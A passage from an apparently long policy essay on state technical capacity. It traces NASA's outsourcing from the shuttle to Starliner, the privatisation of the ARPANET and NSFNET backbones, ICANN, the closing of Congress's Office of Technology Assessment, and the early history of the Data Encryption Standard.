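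In the 1990s NASA handed more of the shuttle's daily operation to companies. A panel under Christopher Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, advised in 1995 that the shuttle was mature enough for a single contractor to run with less supervision. The next year NASA gave most of the work to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Boeing soon took over Rockwell's share. The government still owned the shuttles and paid for every flight. Between 1993 and 2002 the number of civil servants in the shuttle programme fell from about 3,800 to 1,700, and the number of contractor staff fell from about 26,300 to 15,700.

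On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage partly with a computer program called Crater. Its developers had calibrated it on objects hundreds of times smaller than the foam, and the engineers had little experience with it. They concluded that the shuttle could return safely, and NASA's managers agreed. Some engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing, but the managers did not pursue the idea. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

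The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, concluded that years of staff cuts and outsourcing had removed much of the hands-on experience that had once let NASA oversee safety. NASA had moved from "oversight", in which its staff checked the work, to "insight", in which they mostly reviewed the contractor's data and procedures. But some NASA engineers had recognised the danger from the foam that struck the shuttle's wing, and their managers did not act on it. The board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam. Drawing partly on the example of Naval Reactors, it recommended an engineering authority that would be independent of the programme's budget and schedule and would alone be able to waive technical requirements.

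### Commercial cargo

After *Columbia*, President George W. Bush decided to retire the shuttle, so NASA needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In 2005 its new administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside a fixed $500 million to help companies develop their own transport, according to NASA's history of the programme. It began in 2006 and worked like this:

1. NASA described the cargo it needed to move and the safety conditions for approaching the station, but did not specify a rocket or spacecraft.
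2. Companies proposed designs and explained how they would raise money of their own.
3. NASA and each chosen company agreed on a list of milestones, such as a design review, a round of private fundraising or a test flight, with a fixed payment for each.
4. NASA paid when the company met a milestone. If the work cost more than expected, the company had to find the difference.
5. The company owned the design and could sell flights to other customers.
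6. NASA bought actual deliveries under separate contracts.

In August 2006 NASA chose Rocketplane Kistler and SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise the required private funding, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007, having paid about $32 million for the early milestones the company had completed. Orbital Sciences took its place. NASA eventually contributed $396 million to SpaceX's development work and $288 million to Orbital's, less than half the cost in each case.

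In December 2008 NASA signed contracts worth $3.5 billion with SpaceX and Orbital to deliver cargo to the International Space Station, before either company had flown a cargo spacecraft. SpaceX's Dragon reached the station in May 2012 and Orbital's Cygnus in September 2013. Each company later lost a supply flight in an explosion, but the station had other suppliers. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said in a NASA history that without the agency's support the company would be "limping instead of running". SpaceX owned its technology and took financial risks, but the government was an early investor and its most important customer.

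### What Falcon 9 cost

Supporters of commercial contracts often point to Falcon 9, the rocket that launches Dragon. Musk, in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, put its development cost at just over $300 million. SpaceX had also spent about $90 million on Falcon 1, a smaller rocket that contributed some of the technology. NASA verified these figures, which total about $390 million.

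NASA also used a computer model based on past NASA and Air Force projects to estimate what the same rocket would have cost under two approaches. *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (NASA, 2011) reports two sets of results, all in 2010 dollars.

| NASA's estimate | Traditional NASA approach | More commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First version, late 2010 | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
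| Revised version, August 2011 | $1,383 million | $443 million |

SpaceX spent about a tenth of what NASA would have spent according to the first traditional estimate, and more than a quarter according to the revised one. NASA changed its estimates after its staff visited SpaceX and corrected their description of the rocket. More of the hardware came from Falcon 1 or from standard products than they had assumed, and they had entered some structural weight as electronics. The corrections cut the traditional estimate by almost two-thirds, even though the new version covered two test rockets instead of one.

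The revised traditional figure also includes the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs, about $483 million in total, which the revised commercial figure leaves out. These items account for half of the gap between the two figures. Without them, the traditional estimate is about $900 million, roughly twice the commercial one.

Even this remaining difference depends on the analysts' assumptions. They assumed that the commercial approach would have stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management and no government oversight, and that the traditional approach would have the reverse. The model can estimate how much money those conditions would save, but not whether a commercial contract produces them.

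NASA did not analyse in detail why SpaceX had spent so little. SpaceX credited its small workforce, modest facilities and habit of doing work itself. It reckoned that a dollar of work sent to a subcontractor ended up costing three to five dollars. Cheap development does not guarantee cheap launches for the government. According to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025), payments to launch providers for NASA's science missions rose by about 4 per cent a year, while the cost of supplying the station fell. Falcon 9 was cheap to develop by any of these estimates, but they cannot separate the effect of the contract from the ability of SpaceX's engineers. Boeing later did much worse under a fixed-price contract with NASA.

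### Starliner

In 2014 NASA signed a $4.2 billion fixed-price contract with Boeing and a $2.6 billion one with SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It wanted two different spacecraft in case one was late or had to stop flying. The companies would own the spacecraft, and NASA would certify them as safe for its crews. SpaceX's Crew Dragon carried its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner failed to reach the station on its first uncrewed test in 2019, partly because of a software error. Steve Stich, a manager in the programme, said in 2020 that NASA had perhaps paid more attention to SpaceX because SpaceX's methods were newer.

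Starliner launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard, on a test planned to last eight to 14 days. As it approached the station, several thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control of its movement, but they regained it and docked. After months of analysis and ground tests, NASA decided not to risk bringing them home in Starliner, which returned empty in September. They came back on a SpaceX spacecraft in March 2025. NASA still had enough engineering knowledge to judge Starliner unsafe, but it did so only after two of its astronauts had flown in it.

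NASA published its investigation in February 2026 and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpaceQ quotes the report's finding that a "hands-off contract approach limited insight into the Starliner's development". The investigators also faulted Boeing's systems engineering and supervision of subcontractors. According to a passage quoted by the blog Behind the Black, the programme's rules barred NASA teams from giving feedback during key design phases. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator two months before, said this left the agency "without the systems knowledge and development insight" it needed to certify the spacecraft with confidence. In a NASA statement, he also said that managers had let their wish for two working suppliers influence engineering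 decisions.

Isaacman had paid for two flights on Crew Dragon, so his criticism of SpaceX's competitor should be treated with some care. But the investigators had finished their report before he took office, and NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal auditor, largely agreed with it in June 2026. The OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* concludes that NASA was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience, and accepted unrealistic schedules. NASA also had a limited contractual right to see Boeing's data from flight-simulator training, which an informed buyer would have used, but NASA did not. The contract therefore explains only part of NASA's ignorance.

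The fixed price protected NASA's budget from more than $2 billion in extra costs, which Boeing had absorbed by 2025. But Isaacman put the damage from the crewed test at about $200 million, and the auditors questioned $127.9 million that NASA had paid Boeing for later flights that may never happen. They expect certification in 2027 at the earliest. Commercial contracts can still produce a reliable spacecraft, since SpaceX had completed 12 crewed missions under the same programme.

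NASA is buying its next Moon landings in much the same way, from SpaceX and Blue Origin, the company founded by Jeff Bezos. A March 2026 audit found that the SpaceX contract had grown by only 6 per cent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 per cent, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA's Moon Lander Programs*. The audit also found gaps in NASA's oversight of crew safety, including an unresolved disagreement with SpaceX about whether its lander meets the requirement that astronauts be able to fly it manually. Turner (2026) argues in *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* that the contracts let NASA track milestones well but give it little leverage in technical disputes like this one.

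### Dependence on SpaceX

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled much of a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used. Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk for help, and within days SpaceX was delivering terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink to direct drones and artillery. Foreign governments paid for many of the terminals, and in October 2022 Musk said SpaceX could not pay for the service indefinitely. The Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine in 2023.

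In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to provide Starlink coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. There were serious arguments for avoiding escalation, but no American official made the decision. If the network had belonged to the Air Force, the president would have been responsible for the decision. A commercial contract can specify where a service must work, but Ukraine had come to depend on Starlink before the Pentagon had such a contract.

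The American government found itself exposed in June 2025. During a quarrel over a budget bill, President Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, and Musk answered that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon immediately. He withdrew the threat within hours. With Starliner grounded, Dragon was the only American spacecraft that could take astronauts to the station. NASA's alternative was to buy seats from Russia, as it had from 2011 to 2020. Trump's threat would also have been hard to carry out, because cancelling the contracts meant giving up the flights. (The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic raised a similar problem with an AI supplier.)

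SpaceX has just over half of the largest recent award of military launches. In April 2025 the Space Force planned to give it 28 of 54 national security missions over five years, with 19 for United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and seven for Blue Origin. The Space Force assigned SpaceX five of the seven missions for fiscal 2026. The other suppliers have had difficulties. *"Lengthy Note" From Jared Isaacman To NASA* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces a staff message in which Isaacman mentions that NASA employees are helping Blue Origin rebuild its launch pad and investigate what went wrong there.

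The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other customers' orders. But building a second spacecraft would take years, whatever he ordered.

### Regulating passengers and activities in orbit

NASA checks the safety of spacecraft that carry its own astronauts, but private passengers have no equivalent protection. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from regulating the design or operation of spacecraft for the safety of the people aboard. The FAA can act only after a design or practice has caused, or nearly caused, a death or serious injury. The company must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they must give informed consent. Isaacman's two private flights, including a 2024 mission on which he made a spacewalk, took place under these rules.

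Congress reasoned that companies had too little experience for anyone to write good rules, and that early rules might discourage better designs. It meant the ban to last eight years but has repeatedly extended it, most recently in May 2024, to 1 January 2028. In October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites had built for Virgin Galactic, broke up over California during a test flight. The co-pilot died after unlocking part of the tail too early. Federal accident investigators found that the builder had not allowed for this mistake. Some FAA staff told the investigators that managers had held back technical questions to the company that did not directly concern public safety. These staff knew enough to ask about the design, but their agency had authority only over risks to the public.

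The FAA can enforce its rules on public safety, though not always easily. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of Starship, its largest rocket, after the FAA had refused to waive a limit on public risk. The FAA halted further tests until SpaceX had investigated and changed its procedures. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009 for other alleged violations, and Musk threatened to sue. A few months later he was leading Trump's effort to cut federal agencies. Debris from a Starship fell over the Caribbean in January 2025. The FAA approved the next flight before the investigation into that failure had ended, and the second rocket also broke up. There is no public proof that Musk influenced the approval, but he had a say in the future of the agency that was licensing his company.

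Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also makes the government internationally responsible for what its companies do in space. During negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States wanted to let companies in. They compromised by allowing private activity but requiring "authorization and continuing supervision" by the state concerned.

American law does not yet fully meet this duty. The FAA licenses launch and re-entry, the FCC licenses the use of radio frequencies, and the Commerce Department licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. No agency has clear authority over other commercial activities in orbit, such as repairing another satellite or running a private space station. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed dividing that authority between the Commerce and Transportation departments, but Congress did not pass the plan. In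 August 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a procedure for approving new kinds of activity. The same order directed the Transportation Department to loosen its launch rules and speed up environmental reviews.

### Bringing engineering back into NASA

About 4,000 of NASA's 17,500 employees left in 2025 under the Trump administration's programme to shrink the government. In February 2026 Isaacman issued a directive to reverse part of this loss. In the directive, printed in full in *Isaacman Wants to Restore NASA's Core Competencies* (2026), he wrote that reliance on contractors had eroded NASA's abilities, increased risk and added more than a billion dollars a year in overhead. The Bell Report had raised much the same concern in 1962.

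Isaacman gave the heads of NASA's centres 30 days to identify outsourced work and jobs that should return to the civil service. He also wanted NASA employees to spend time inside companies, and he wanted contracts to guarantee the agency the drawings, software and parts it needed to repair what it had bought. This last demand affects a central term of the commercial model, under which companies accepted some of the financial risk in exchange for owning their designs. In March he announced "NASA Force", which would bring in engineers from industry for about two years, as *Isaacman's "NASA Force" Envisions Term-Limited Industry Positions in NASA* (2026) reports. They could supply missing skills quickly, but they would leave with much of what they had learned at NASA.

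By September 2026, according to the message Cowing published, NASA had sent its own teams to suppliers to speed up late parts and was building some components itself. But not every job converted from contractor to federal employee restores engineering knowledge. One group of contractors sworn in as federal employees in August, under the directive on technical competencies, worked in a finance office, according to NASA.

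The task is large. Contractors make up 75 per cent of NASA's workforce by Isaacman's count, according to SAN's *Why NASA wants to own its brilliance once again*. The agency spent more than $18 billion on their services in fiscal 2024, according to National Law Review's *NASA Insourcing*. Estella Hernández Gillette, who leads an association of former NASA staff in Houston, told SAN that she had seen such swings in hiring before.

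Some engineers also say that NASA has been damaging its in-house abilities. At the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, managers have moved staff out of laboratories since November 2025 to save money. Seven current and former employees told NPR that they had lost equipment, workspaces and colleagues because of the moves (*NASA rushed engineers out of their labs. They say it risks future space missions*, 2026). A radio laboratory lost a $6 million antenna chamber, and a satellite called GRITSS launched in July before its engineers could test whether it could communicate with Earth. NASA says that it was removing waste and avoiding tens of millions of dollars in maintenance.

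NASA's outside safety panel has urged it to keep a strong and independent technical authority as it buys more services, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). In its 2026 reorganisation, NASA also made its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, chief engineer, and said this would protect independence in critical engineering decisions. But in his September message, Isaacman names Kshatriya among the leaders pressing suppliers to get back on schedule, and the *Columbia* board wanted engineering judgement kept separate from schedule pressure.

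## The internet, 1969–1998: a public network handed to companies

The internet is a worldwide collection of separately owned computer networks that exchange data under common rules. American public agencies paid for the first of these networks and most of the research behind the rules, but in 1995 they left the main long-distance routes to companies. In space, NASA remained a customer that certifies the craft carrying its astronauts. No federal agency took a similar role in the internet. The third step in Buchanan's argument is that understanding a technology gives the state the capacity to regulate it. The internet's history is hard to reconcile with this step, unless the government had the capacity and chose not to use it.

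### A small office and its contractors

The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in 1958, after Sputnik. ARPA had no laboratories of its own, and its computing office, which also funded much early American AI research, consisted of a director and a few programme managers. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), most managers came from universities for about two years and had wide freedom to define projects and choose who would do them.

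Robert Taylor, who became director in 1966, had three terminals in his office because he used three distant computers that were not connected to one another. He wanted ARPA's researchers to share these expensive machines, so he recruited Larry Roberts from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to design a network. ARPA had already given Roberts a contract for network research in 1965, according to Living Internet's *Lawrence Roberts Manages The ARPANET Program*.

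The design relied on packet switching. A telephone call holds a line open throughout, which wastes capacity when computers send data in short bursts. Packet switching cuts the data into small pieces, each carrying its destination address, so many users can share a line and the pieces can travel around a broken link. Paul Baran of RAND had proposed such a network to survive a nuclear attack, and a British government laboratory had developed much the same idea.

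In December 1968 ARPA hired Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Massachusetts, to build the switching computers. IBM did not bid. The first one began operating at the University of California, Los Angeles, in September 1969, and by June 1974 the ARPANET had 46, 20 of them at government agencies. History of Computer Communications' *Commercializing Arpanet 1972* gives a cost estimate of $10 million for the first four years, including attaching the sites' own computers. That was a little over 1 per cent of ARPA's spending.

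AT&T leased lines to the ARPANET but did not want a larger role in it. Taylor recalled Bell Laboratories engineers saying in 1967 that packet switching would not work. They also disagreed with ARPA about what a network was for. *The Backbone* (2018) explains that AT&T's engineers saw themselves as responsible for the whole service between callers, while ARPA's researchers wanted a plain channel and thought that what they sent through it was not the operator's concern.

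ARPA had no legal authority to run a communications service, so in 1971 Roberts offered the working network to AT&T, which refused it. BBN was also reluctant, partly because it did not want to deal with the FCC, the telephone regulator. It changed its mind after three employees, who argued that technology paid for with public money should be open to anyone, left to start a rival. BBN then set up Telenet to sell a similar service and hired Roberts to run it.

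Roberts's departure illustrates a weakness of ARPA's system. The office was a very well-informed buyer because its managers had done the same research as the people they paid, but they took this knowledge with them when they left. In January 1974, consultants under Baran recommended that a consortium take over the ARPANET, with common standards and permanently open entry, because they feared that a few firms would otherwise dominate the business. Instead, the Defense Communications Agency, which ran military networks, took it over in July 1975.

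### TCP/IP and the military network

ARPA was also paying for experimental radio and satellite networks. In 1973 Robert Kahn, then at ARPA, and Vinton Cerf of Stanford University began to design rules for connecting the networks, which became TCP/IP. The internet protocol (IP) gives each machine an address and moves packets from one network to the next. The transmission control protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order and has any missing ones sent again. ARPA paid teams at Stanford, BBN and University College London to implement the rules. It also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build networking into a version of Unix, the operating system most researchers used.

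The Defense Department ordered every site on the ARPANET to switch to TCP/IP by 1 January 1983. During 1982 the network's managers twice blocked the old protocol for a day or two, to show slow sites that they would be cut off if they didn't switch. The managers could do this because the department paid for the network and decided who could use it. Later in 1983 the department moved 68 of the 113 switching computers to a separate military network, MILNET. The armed forces still had their own network and people to run it, so they had less reason to care who controlled the civilian one.

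The American state kept some control through the protocols in 1983, as Kim points out, but less in the years that followed. Anyone may use a published protocol, and no agency can recall it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary group of engineers, now maintains these standards, and government employees take part on the same terms as everyone else.

Federal officials did try to choose the next network standard, but the one they chose failed to replace TCP/IP, which ARPA had funded and built. From August 1990 they required agencies buying network equipment to specify a rival set of protocols from the international standards bodies. Few agencies made much use of these protocols, and the Commerce Department dropped the requirement in 1995. Whatever ARPA had learned by building TCP/IP did not reach the people who wrote the purchasing rules.

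### The National Science Foundation's backbone

In 1979 the United States had about 120 university computer science departments, but only 15 of the ARPANET's sites were at these universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency that funds university research, therefore built its own networks. In 1986 it opened NSFNET to link five supercomputer centres. Dennis Jennings, who led the project, had decided that it would serve researchers in general, use TCP/IP and have three levels, with campus networks connecting to regional networks and these to a national backbone. Kesan and Shah's *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, a 2001 legal study of how the government privatised the internet, argues that technical choices like these amounted to regulation, though the NSF did not describe them that way.

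The first backbone was too slow, so in 1987 the NSF asked for bids to improve and run it. Three of the six proposals met the technical requirements, at prices of $40 million, $25 million and $14 million. The NSF chose the cheapest, although another scored higher on technical merit. The winning bid came from Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, with IBM and the telephone company MCI. IBM promised $10 million in equipment and services, and MCI's discount and the state of Michigan's contribution were worth about $5 million each. Together, these contributions exceeded what the NSF was offering.

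The NSF allowed traffic on its backbone only in support of research and education. Lexis, a legal database, could use it to serve law students but not Apple's lawyers. Officials understood that banning other traffic would encourage companies to build unrestricted networks, and regional networks began to set up businesses to do so. The NSF let some commercial email services connect as an experiment, reasoning that researchers could then write to more people. Nobody policed the ban closely, and users routinely broke it with personal email. In 1992 Congress allowed other traffic as long as it made the network more useful for research and education.

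### The dispute over ANS

In June 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI told the NSF that they were forming a non-profit company, Advanced Network Services (ANS), to run the backbone for them. Stephen Wolff, who headed the NSF's networking division, agreed in a letter that September to let ANS connect commercial users. Neither side mentioned this when the partners announced the company a week later. ANS sold its own service over the same physical lines as the public backbone, and in May 1991 it created a for-profit subsidiary to sell commercial access. The NSF published the agreement only after a competitor asked for it, about a year after Wolff's letter.

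The competitors had meanwhile built an exchange where they passed traffic to one another. ANS refused to join on the usual terms because joining would have ended its monopoly on commercial access to the public backbone. William Schrader, who ran a rival called PSI, compared the NSF's decision to "giving a federal park to K-mart". Congress held a hearing in March 1992, and ANS connected to the exchange that June.

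The NSF's inspector general found no record of the reasons for the decision and no sign that anyone had reviewed it, but thought that opening the network to commerce was within the agency's mandate. Kesan and Shah also quote Milo Medin, a network manager at NASA, who wrote in 1992 that the NSF's staff were "hopelessly overburdened with other work", not incompetent or unwilling to supervise ANS.

### Closing the public backbone

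The NSF handled the next stage more openly. It published a draft plan in June 1992, received more than 200 pages of comments, and issued a final version in May 1993. Regional networks would buy long-distance service from competing companies, which would exchange traffic at four public access points. Telephone and network companies would run the access points, and the NSF would fund them at first. A separate organisation would keep the routing information consistent, and MCI would operate a new high-speed network for a small group of researchers. Merit shut down the old backbone on 30 April 1995, and in August 1996 the NSF announced that it would stop funding the access points.

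| Question | ARPANET, about 1976 | NSF backbone, about 1991 | Backbones after 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | The Defense Department | The NSF, IBM, MCI and Michigan | Customers |
| Who owned the equipment? | The government; AT&T owned the lines | The contractors | Competing companies |
| Who operated it? | BBN, under contract | ANS, for Merit | The companies |
| Who understood it? | BBN and university researchers; ARPA's managers while they served | Engineers at Merit, IBM and MCI; a few NSF staff | The companies' engineers |
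| Who could command? | The Defense Department | The NSF, through its agreement with Merit | No single body |

The NSF left two proposed rules out of the plan. Medin's office at NASA wanted the NSF to set performance requirements for the access points, because traffic was growing fast. Mitchell Kapor of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group that campaigns for civil liberties online, wanted a rule on interconnection to stop large networks from shutting out small ones. He suggested that the NSF could write it into contracts, the FCC could impose it, or the companies could agree to it themselves.

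The access points became congested. InterNAP, a company that sold a way around them, said the access points lost 10 to 40 per cent of packets at busy times. The largest networks exchanged traffic at private sites, and in 1997 one of them, UUNET, announced that it would no longer exchange traffic with smaller networks free of charge. By 2000 five companies controlled 80 per cent of the American backbone. Kesan and Shah blame the lack of an interconnection rule. Shane Greenstein, an economist they cite, thought that the NSF had got the privatisation right, with some luck, but he was considering the thousands of small firms that sold connections to the public.

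The government also kept some of its power over the backbone. In 1998, American and European competition authorities made MCI sell its internet business before WorldCom, which owned UUNET, could buy MCI. Two years later they opposed WorldCom's merger with Sprint, and the companies abandoned it. The officials had never run a network, but they used general competition law and could demand the companies' records. They could act only when a firm proposed a merger or broke the law.

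### The 1997 policy and ICANN

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which Ira Magaziner, a senior White House adviser, had prepared. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The framework called on governments to avoid undue restrictions on online trade and to keep any necessary rules simple and predictable. President Clinton also told the Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine.

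The directory starts from one small file, the root, which lists the computers responsible for .com, .uk and every other ending. Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, describes control of this file as a singular power, because a name missing from it is invisible to most users (Froomkin 2000). Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, had managed names and addresses for years under Defense Department contracts. The company Network Solutions registered names under an agreement with the NSF, which let it start charging for them in 1995. Investors had bought the company that year for $3.9 million, and it was later worth $21 billion.

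In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the 12 secondary root servers to copy the file from his computer instead of Network Solutions', and all eight did. He did not ask the US government bodies that ran the other four. He called the change a test and reversed it within days, when Magaziner objected. The government's authority over the root depended on a few contracts and the cooperation of volunteers, who obeyed when it gave an order.

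The Commerce Department first considered issuing a formal rule, but it would have needed authority from Congress to do so. In June 1998 it instead published a policy statement inviting the private sector to create a body to manage internet names and addresses. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, opened that autumn. Froomkin argued that the department was making public policy through a private company to avoid the procedures that agencies must legally follow.

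The department kept a contract with ICANN and the right to approve changes to the root. It rarely interfered in public, but in 2005 it asked ICANN to delay a new .xxx ending for pornography after thousands of Americans complained. ICANN did not approve the ending until 2011. Other governments disliked this arrangement, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Kehl (2015) told Congress that about 1.8 billion people had come online since 2004, most of them outside the United States. The Obama administration had said in 2014 that it would give up its role if no government or group of governments replaced it. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge rejected four states' request to block the change.

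Grabowski's *Should the U.S. Reclaim Control of the Internet* later accused ICANN of financial mismanagement and internal power struggles. Those complaints are about how a private company is run, and the directory has kept working. The Commerce Department has retained a separate agreement that limits the wholesale price of .com names. It gave up supervising the root file after 18 years for diplomatic reasons, and nobody seriously argued that its staff could not understand the file.

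### Congress closes its technology office

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get technical advice independent of the president's agencies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, governed it. By the 1990s it had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million.

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment usually began with a request from a committee chairman. Staff analysts carried it out, with contractors when needed. A panel of outside experts and interested groups advised them and criticised drafts, but did not have to agree with the result. A large study could take two years. Russell Peterson, the second director, tried to set the office's agenda himself and lasted barely a year. His successor, John Gibbons, who came from Oak Ridge, went back to answering requests and had reports set out options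 without recommending one (*Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia article).

In 1989, a year before Wolff's letter about ANS, a report by the office found that the officials coordinating the research networks were unsure how to hand them over to companies. The members of Congress who questioned the NSF in 1992 therefore had a source of information other than the agency and its contractors.

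Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to shrink the government. The Senate Republicans' policy committee suggested that the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, could take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Critics also complained that OTA's reports arrived too late to affect votes, and some Republicans had resented its doubts about President Reagan's missile defence plan. Congress stopped funding OTA, which closed on 29 September 1995, five months after the public internet backbone did.

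Congress's other support offices did not gain the staff to replace OTA. Between 1985 and the mid-2010s, Congress cut staff by 29 per cent at the Congressional Research Service, 41 per cent at the GAO, its auditor, and half on House committees, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018). The GAO began trial technology assessments in 2002 and created a dedicated science team in 2019, which has since grown to more than 100 people. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), an outside study for Congress recommended strengthening the GAO and the research service. The study did not examine whether to bring OTA back, because Congress had already been building up the GAO. Others still call for a separate successor, including the Ash Center in *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024).

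When the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Congress probably lost a useful source of independent advice, though it had often ignored that advice. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* cites hearings on social media, cryptocurrency and AI at which members seemed not to understand the subject. But members can ask poor questions even when they have good advice. In June 1995, while the office was still open, the Senate voted 84 to 16 to ban indecent material online where children might see it. The Supreme Court struck down the main provisions two years later, partly because they would have restricted what adults could read. The office's advice could also have an effect. In 1983 it reported that there was little evidence for using lie detectors to screen job applicants, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

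### Lost capacity or a deliberate choice

Most of the evidence suggests that the government chose to hand the network to companies. In 1989 Senator Al Gore introduced a bill for a national research network that the government would phase out once commercial networks could meet researchers' needs. No witness at the hearing opposed private ownership, and the first Bush administration wanted companies to pay even sooner. Kesan and Shah note that in December 1992 Gore, then vice-president-elect, announced that the private sector would pay for the "information highways" on the same day that telephone companies gave his party $90,000. The timing looks bad, but his 1989 bill had already planned for private ownership.

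Some failures do look like a lack of capacity. Neither Congress nor the White House made any agency responsible for managing the transfer, and the NSF's staff were overworked. But federal officials had the knowledge they needed for the two missing rules. NASA's engineers had told the NSF that the access points would need performance requirements. The NSF was a research funder with no general power to regulate companies, and it lost its contractual control over the backbone when it stopped paying. The FCC had legal powers over telephone companies but mostly left the internet alone.

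This restraint arguably helped the internet grow. Anyone could start a website or an internet service without asking permission, and by 2000 more than 100 million Americans were online. France had taken the opposite course in the 1980s, when its state telephone company gave households free terminals for a network called Minitel. Millions used it years before most Americans had heard of the internet, but the company controlled the system centrally, and Minitel changed slowly before closing in 2012.

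The American success also depended on the regulation of telephone companies. From 1968 the FCC required AT&T to let customers attach other firms' equipment, later including modems, to its lines. In 1983 it exempted computer services from the per-minute fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. Most Americans paid a flat rate for local calls, so they could stay online for hours at no extra charge. The FCC, which had not built the ARPANET, had learned what it needed from years of disputes about telephones and computers.

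The case for restraint was strongest when providers were small and numerous, and officials later found it hard to change course. In 2015 the FCC brought broadband under telephone law and claimed authority to settle disputes over interconnection, roughly the power Kapor had asked for in 1991. It repealed the rules in 2017 under a Republican chairman and restored them in 2024 under a Democratic one. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that Congress had not given the FCC that authority.

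## Encryption and network security since 1976: the state loses its monopoly on expertise

The American government mostly chose not to regulate the internet, but it tried for more than twenty years to control encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. Until the 1970s, most American expertise in encryption belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. If Buchanan's argument is right, encryption should have been easier to regulate than most technologies.

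### Keys and the Data Encryption Standard

An encryption method scrambles data using a secret number called a key. Two people who share a key can read each other's messages. Anyone else must find a flaw in the method or try every possible key. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys and about 72,000 trillion 56-bit keys.

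In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, asked the public for a method to protect the government's unclassified computer data. Smid and Branstad, who both worked at the bureau, recall in *The Data Encryption Standard* that the replies showed how little of the technology was public. The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate any proposals, or to supply a method if nobody else did. IBM submitted a method in 1974, and the bureau published it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977.

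IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, but the DES key had only 56 bits. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, wrote to the bureau in 1975 that he and his colleague Whitfield Diffie thought DES might be very vulnerable to an intelligence agency. He estimated that $20 million would buy a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try every DES key in about 20 hours. Critics also suspected that the NSA had hidden a "trap door" in DES, because the government kept some of the reasons for its design secret.

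Senate staff investigated the NSA's role in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and cleared the agency of tampering. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had helped indirectly with the design. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that changes suggested by the NSA seem to have strengthened DES against an attack that few people outside the agency and IBM then knew about. Academic researchers published this attack only around 1990. Until then, the NSA could not explain its advice without revealing the attack, so outsiders could not tell whether the agency had helped or sabotaged the standard.

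Richard George, who evaluated DES for the NSA, said in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the agency wanted the method to be as strong as possible because American banks and government offices would use it. That is hard to reconcile with the shorter key. Hellman's warning proved sound in 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

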